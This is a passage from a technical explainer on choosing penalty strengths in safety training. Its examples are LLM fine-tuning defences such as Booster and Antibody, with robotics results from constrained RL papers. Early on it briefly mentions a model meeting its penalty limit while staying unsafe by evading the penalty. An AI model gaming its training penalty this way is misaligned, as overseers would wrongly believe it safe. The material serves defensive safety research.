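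The multiplier λ is rarely adjusted using a metric like the harmful score, because each measurement would require fine-tuning and testing the model again. It is normally adjusted using the penalised quantity P, or the average cost in reinforcement learning. If training works, a stronger penalty can't raise P, so this feedback has the right sign. But λ can settle at a value that meets the limit on P while the model is still unsafe, for example because it evades the penalty. If training is unstable, raising λ can also raise P, which raises λ again, so λ keeps growing.

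### Choosing which strengths to test

A sweep requires no assumptions about the shape of the curve, but its settings have to cover the right range and should include λ = 0 for comparison.

The value λ = 1 has no fixed meaning, so it is hard to know where to centre the sweep. One solution, from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020), is to rescale the penalty's gradient to the same length as the reward's, so that the two have equal influence at λ = 1. When the paper's experiments made rewards ten times larger or smaller, agents learned almost identically with this adjustment and very differently without it. A developer who uses it can centre the sweep on 1.

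Strengths should rise by a constant factor, usually between two and ten. A sweep that multiplies λ by r each time will hit any good region whose upper end is at least r times its lower end. Booster scores below 10% for λ from about 4.6 to 28, a factor of six, so steps of ten could miss that region. Testing 0.3, 3, 30 and 300 would give scores of roughly 17% at λ = 3 and 11% at λ = 30, and the developer might conclude that the defence can't reach the target. Steps of about three are a reasonable compromise, covering the range from 0.1 to 100 in seven runs, compared with four for steps of ten and eleven for steps of two.

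If strength is the number of training steps, a single run can show how the safety metric changes with strength. The developer saves the model at intervals and tests each copy, as in early stopping based on accuracy against PGD attacks.

### When to stop raising the strength

The sweep should continue until the metric has clearly reversed direction or λ reaches a limit the developer set in advance. That limit could be the strength at which the model becomes useless for its task. With Adam, it could be the strength at which the task contributes less than about 1% of each update, because raising λ further changes little.

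One worse score at a higher penalty doesn't show that strengthening the penalty has begun to worsen the safety metric, and even two may not. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained simulated robots to move while keeping their average motor torque below 25%, to make the motors last longer. The table gives the results for two robots at four fixed penalty strengths and with an adaptive multiplier.

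| λ | Swimmer: torque | Swimmer: reward | Humanoid: torque | Humanoid: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.4% | 94.4 | 28.6% | 617.1 |
| 0.00001 | 37.4% | 65.1 | 28.1% | 617.1 |
| 0.1 | 32.8% | 16.5 | 28.5% | 1,151.8 |
| 100 | 2.4% | 11.7 | 30.5% | 119.4 |
| Adaptive | 24.0% | 72.7 | 24.3% | 606.1 |

A developer who stopped the swimmer's sweep at λ = 0.1 would have seen two penalties in a row do worse than no penalty. At λ = 100, torque fell to 2.4%, but the swimmer also earned very little reward. These settings are spaced by factors of 10,000 and 1,000, so a finer sweep might well have found a useful strength between 0.1 and 100.

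### Refining and repeating

After the first pass for Booster, adding a setting or two between λ = 20 and λ = 50 would show how far λ can rise before safety deteriorates. Adding settings close to the best score would add little information, because the scores at λ = 10 and λ = 20 differ by 0.8 points, which is less than the error from the choice of test prompts.

The developer should then repeat the runs with new random seeds at λ = 0, the preferred λ, and the next higher λ. The results will show whether a small increase in λ would be dangerous.

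A setting in a broad region of good scores is safer than one in a narrow region with a slightly better minimum. One way to apply this is to judge each setting by the worst score among itself and its two neighbours. For Booster, that gives 26.0% at λ = 5, 8.3% at λ = 10 and 23.4% at λ = 20. By this rule, λ = 10 is the best choice, even though λ = 20 has the lowest individual score. The extra margin is useful because the best λ varies with the customer's task.

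One penalty in *Antibody*, which trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step, works about equally well across a broad range of strengths. The harmful score was 4.44% without this penalty, 1.24% at a strength of 0.05, and 1.72% at both 0.1 and 0.5. These are averages over three seeds with 699 test prompts, so the rise from 1.24% to 1.72% could be chance. A developer who chose 0.5 instead of 0.05 would therefore lose little, despite the tenfold difference in strength.

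### Tuning the learning rate as well

Some turning points disappear with smaller updates, so the developer should also try the strongest penalty settings that matter with a lower learning rate and proportionally more training steps.

The run at λ = 0 needs to be tuned as carefully as the penalised runs. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on harmless instructions without any safety penalty. By adjusting settings such as the learning rate and batch size, they cut the share of harmful requests it answered from 15.96% to 4.62%, while keeping it about as useful. They identified refusals by keywords, which is crude, but the difference is large. A developer who tuned these settings only for the penalised runs could credit the penalty with an improvement that came from the tuning.

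Tuning the learning rate separately at each λ shows how safe each penalty strength can be, which is what a developer needs to know when choosing one. Holding the learning rate fixed is better for finding the cause of a reversal, because only λ changes.

### Choosing on one test and reporting another

The prompts used to choose λ should be separate from those used to report the result, and both should be separate from the training data. *Antibody* points out that the safety training, attack and test examples overlapped in the datasets behind several fine-tuning defences, including Booster. Its own tests used three separate sets.

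The final test of a fine-tuning defence should include other harmful data, more passes through the data and higher learning rates, because new prompts alone don't show whether the model resists attacks that differ from those in training. In *Antibody*'s tests, Booster's harmful score rose significantly as fine-tuning increased from 10 to 100 passes, while Antibody's stayed below 10%. Antibody's score rose sharply when the customer's learning rate was ten times the default. A developer who chose and reported λ using only the default attack would have missed both weaknesses.

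If the model does badly on the final test and the developer tries another λ and reruns the same test, that test becomes part of the search for λ. The developer then needs a new test to produce the result they report.

### What a sweep costs

Safety training with Booster took 1.86 hours in Huang and colleagues' tests, and fine-tuning took another 0.1. A reasonable sweep might look like this.

| Purpose | Runs | Hours |
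|---|---|---|
| Zero, and seven strengths from 0.1 to 100 | 8 | 15.7 |
| Two more strengths near the upper edge of the good region | 2 | 3.9 |
| Half the learning rate and twice the steps, at three strengths | 3 | 11.5 |
| Two repeats each of the preferred strength, the next stronger one and zero | 6 | 11.8 |
| Total | 19 | 42.9 |

That takes about 22 times as much compute time as training one model. Fine-tuning is much faster than Booster's safety training, so testing all 19 models against three more fine-tuning attacks would add only about six hours, plus the time to generate and score the answers.

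For a very large model, 19 runs may be too expensive. The developer can sweep a smaller model first, but should not simply copy its best λ. Ramirez and colleagues warn that coefficients rarely transfer between problems, and that a value that works for one architecture or dataset may fail on another. The small sweep can still suggest which strengths to test on the large model, and at least one of them should be well above the small model's apparent best.

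### Raising the penalty gradually

Developers can also change the penalty during training, or replace it with a stated limit. The table lists each approach's benefits and remaining assumptions.

| Approach | Main use | Assumption that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual increase | Letting the model learn its task first | The final strength is a good one |
| Cap on the multiplier | Preventing runaway growth | The cap is below any turning point |
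| PID control | Reducing oscillation and overshoot | Raising λ lowers the measured cost |
| Antibody's adaptive λ | Keeping P falling when refusal training would raise it | Lowering P makes the model safer |
| Stated constraint | Reaching a known limit without searching for λ | Meeting the limit makes the model safe |

λ can start near zero and rise gradually to its final value during training. This helps when a strong early penalty would stop an agent from exploring, as it did for the robot arm that stayed near its starting position. It doesn't help if the final value is too high. In the one-parameter example with a learning rate of 0.1, training would still diverge once λ passed 19, however slowly it increased.

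How quickly the penalty increases also matters. Tessler and colleagues prove that their adaptive method converges, but the proof requires λ to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that the agent may then break the limit many times before the penalty takes full effect, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a real robot.

### Capping the multiplier

Tessler and colleagues keep λ between zero and a maximum. Their theory allows an infinite maximum if every local minimum of the cost meets the limit, because an agent that keeps reducing its cost will then eventually comply. Otherwise, the agent can get stuck at a policy that breaks the limit, and an uncapped λ would keep growing.

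Capping λ at 20 would have kept an adaptive version of Booster out of the range where the harmful score rose. But if the target were 3%, λ would climb to 20 and stay there, with a harmful score of about 5%. A cap therefore doesn't guarantee that the target is met, and the developer needs to test a range of fixed strengths to know where to set it.

### PID control

The usual multiplier, λ, keeps rising until the cost reaches the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. By that point λ is too high, so the agent becomes overcautious. Then λ falls too far and the violations return.

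Stooke and colleagues treat this as a problem in control engineering. Their method, PID control, is a standard way of holding a quantity at a target, and its name refers to three terms: proportional, integral and derivative. After measuring the cost J_C against the limit d, it computes

Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D weight the proportional, integral and derivative terms. The integral I is the running total used by the usual multiplier method, and setting K_P and K_D to zero gives that method. The proportional term depends on the current violation and becomes zero when the cost falls to the limit. The derivative term raises λ when the cost is increasing, even while the cost is still below the limit.

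Suppose the limit is 25, the cost has just fallen from 50 to 40, and the integral I was 100. With K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1, Δ is 15, I becomes 115 and D is zero, so λ is 1.5 + 1.15 = 2.65. If the next cost is exactly 25, λ drops to 1.15. With the integral term alone, λ would have been 1.15 both times. A developer could get a faster response only by raising K_I, which leaves a larger accumulated penalty to bring down later.

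Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, where simulated robots cross an arena with hazards. The usual multiplier caused oscillation or overshoot in most environments. In one difficult task, adding the proportional term eliminated the oscillation at four cost limits while keeping rewards high. Across four tasks, it reduced the total violation during training when K_I was below 0.1. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in another test.

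A high K_I could also stop the oscillation without the other terms, but λ then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. The speed at which λ reacts is therefore another strength setting that can be too high.

Past a turning point, raising the penalty strength λ worsens the safety metric, and all three PID terms respond by raising λ again. PID control would therefore push λ into the dangerous range faster than the usual multiplier update.

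An adaptive multiplier can succeed where a few fixed strengths fail. None of the four fixed values kept Tessler and colleagues' humanoid within the torque limit, and the strongest gave the highest torque. The adaptive multiplier met the limit with almost the same reward as training without a penalty. Across all six robots, it met the limit for three and exceeded it by less than two percentage points for the others. Because the multiplier changes as the robot learns, training can take a path that no fixed value would produce. A fixed value between 0.1 and 100 might also have worked.

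### Antibody's adaptive λ

*Antibody* uses a penalty P that is nearly the same as Booster's, but recalculates its weight at every step. Let g_f be the gradient of the loss on refusals and g_P the gradient of the penalty. The weight is

λ_t = max(0, ξ − (g_f · g_P)/‖g_P‖²)

where ξ is a constant, set to 5 in the tests. If refusal training has no effect on P, then λ_t = 5. If refusal training already lowers P, the weight is smaller, and if it raises P, the weight is larger.

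After substituting λ_t, the update combines ξ g_P with the part of g_f that is perpendicular to g_P whenever λ_t is positive. A small enough step therefore lowers P at the chosen rate. But the rule also removes any part of refusal training that conflicts with the penalty. If Booster fails at high λ because the penalty overwhelms refusal, this rule doesn't address the cause.

The adaptive weight did improve on a constant λ at ordinary strength. Adding it to Booster cut the harmful score from 15.88% to 8.97% after fine-tuning on news classification. Antibody's harmful scores were already low, and the adaptive weight reduced their average over three tasks from 1.89% to 1.32%, while average task accuracy fell from 65.67% to 65.24%. The developer still has to choose ξ, and results at a single value can't show whether a stronger penalty would eventually raise the harmful score.

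### Stating a constraint instead

Ramirez and colleagues argue that if a quantity has to stay below a limit, developers should put the limit into the problem itself:

minimise f(w) subject to P(w) ≤ ε

An adaptive multiplier then finds the weight during training. The developer chooses ε, which has the same units as P and a clear meaning, instead of λ, which has neither. In the example with half the parameters set to zero, a constrained method needs one run instead of the five steps bisection took. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues), the source of this example, criticises the penalty approach because its trial and error takes a lot of computation. The constrained runs took 1.6% longer than penalised ones in that task and 5.2% longer in a small classification task.

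Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties are easier to implement than constraints and that moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. They also accept that many quantities are preferences without a natural threshold, so a hard limit would be arbitrary, and that constrained training can be unstable and has its own settings to tune. But they argue that none of this justifies weakening a genuine requirement into something that training can trade for performance. They recommend using penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements.

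The argument is strongest when the training objective can measure the requirement directly, as it can with the number of zeros. For a requirement such as "harmful score below 10% after fine-tuning", training can only limit a stand-in. With Booster, the developer would have to sweep ε instead of λ to find which limit on P gives a harmful score below 10%, and a tighter limit could also make the model less safe.

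Constraints can still prevent some reversals. In unlearning, the loss on forgotten articles should match the loss on articles the model has never seen, which was 3 in the earlier example. The method also handles equality constraints, whose multipliers can become negative, so a constraint that sets the loss to 3 would raise it from 1.5 or lower it from 9, whereas gradient ascent only raises it. In Booster, the developer could minimise P subject to a limit on the refusal loss, which would prevent a strong penalty from lowering P by giving up refusals on the training data.

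### When no strength is good enough

If the best result in a careful sweep still misses the target, the developer has to change something other than λ.

The form of the penalty may be at fault. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on training driving agents. They judged that 13 rewarded or penalised behaviour that usually goes with good or bad driving, as well as outcomes such as collisions. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably, and a larger coefficient would discourage it more. Knox and colleagues advise designers to measure outcomes, to check whether any bad behaviour the agent has learned earns a reward, and to look for harms that the reward leaves out.

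Penalising only the final outcome can fail too. In Hao's tests, a larger collision penalty gave the robot arm little extra margin, while a penalty for coming close to a pillar gave it plenty. Knox and colleagues don't rule out guidance like this second penalty, but recommend defining it separately from the true objective and reporting both. The developer can then see whether the guidance score improves while the outcome gets worse.

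Better data can help more than a stronger penalty. In preference training, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in pairs whose preferred answer was unsafe improved safety more than any margin tested without the swap. *Antibody* also varied the amount of data in Booster's safety training, using equal numbers of refusals and harmful answers. Booster's average harmful score over three tasks fell from 39.3% with 1,000 examples of each to 25.0% with 2,500 and 13.1% with 4,972.

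The penalty may also cover too little of the model or of the training process. On school mathematics problems, Antibody's version of the Booster penalty lowered the harmful score from 23.94% to 13.02%. Adding protection during the customer's fine-tuning lowered it to 4.44%, and adding the extra refusal penalty lowered it to 1.24%. The fine-tuning protection takes the ratio of the model's probability for each training answer to its probability for a standard refusal, and gives less weight to examples where this ratio is low. If the natural logarithm of the ratio is 2 for a mathematics problem and −3 for a harmful request, the problem counts about 150 times as much as the request.

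Fine-tuning can sometimes be made safer without a safety penalty. Kim and colleagues kept a running average of the model's parameters during fine-tuning, starting from the original model, so that no single update could move the average far. This method used no safety data and reduced the share of harmful requests that the model answered to about 3%.

Changing the penalty's form, dataset or scope produces a new strength curve, so the developer has to repeat the sweep to find the new turning point. The results at λ = 0 can be reused if the rest of the training hasn't changed.
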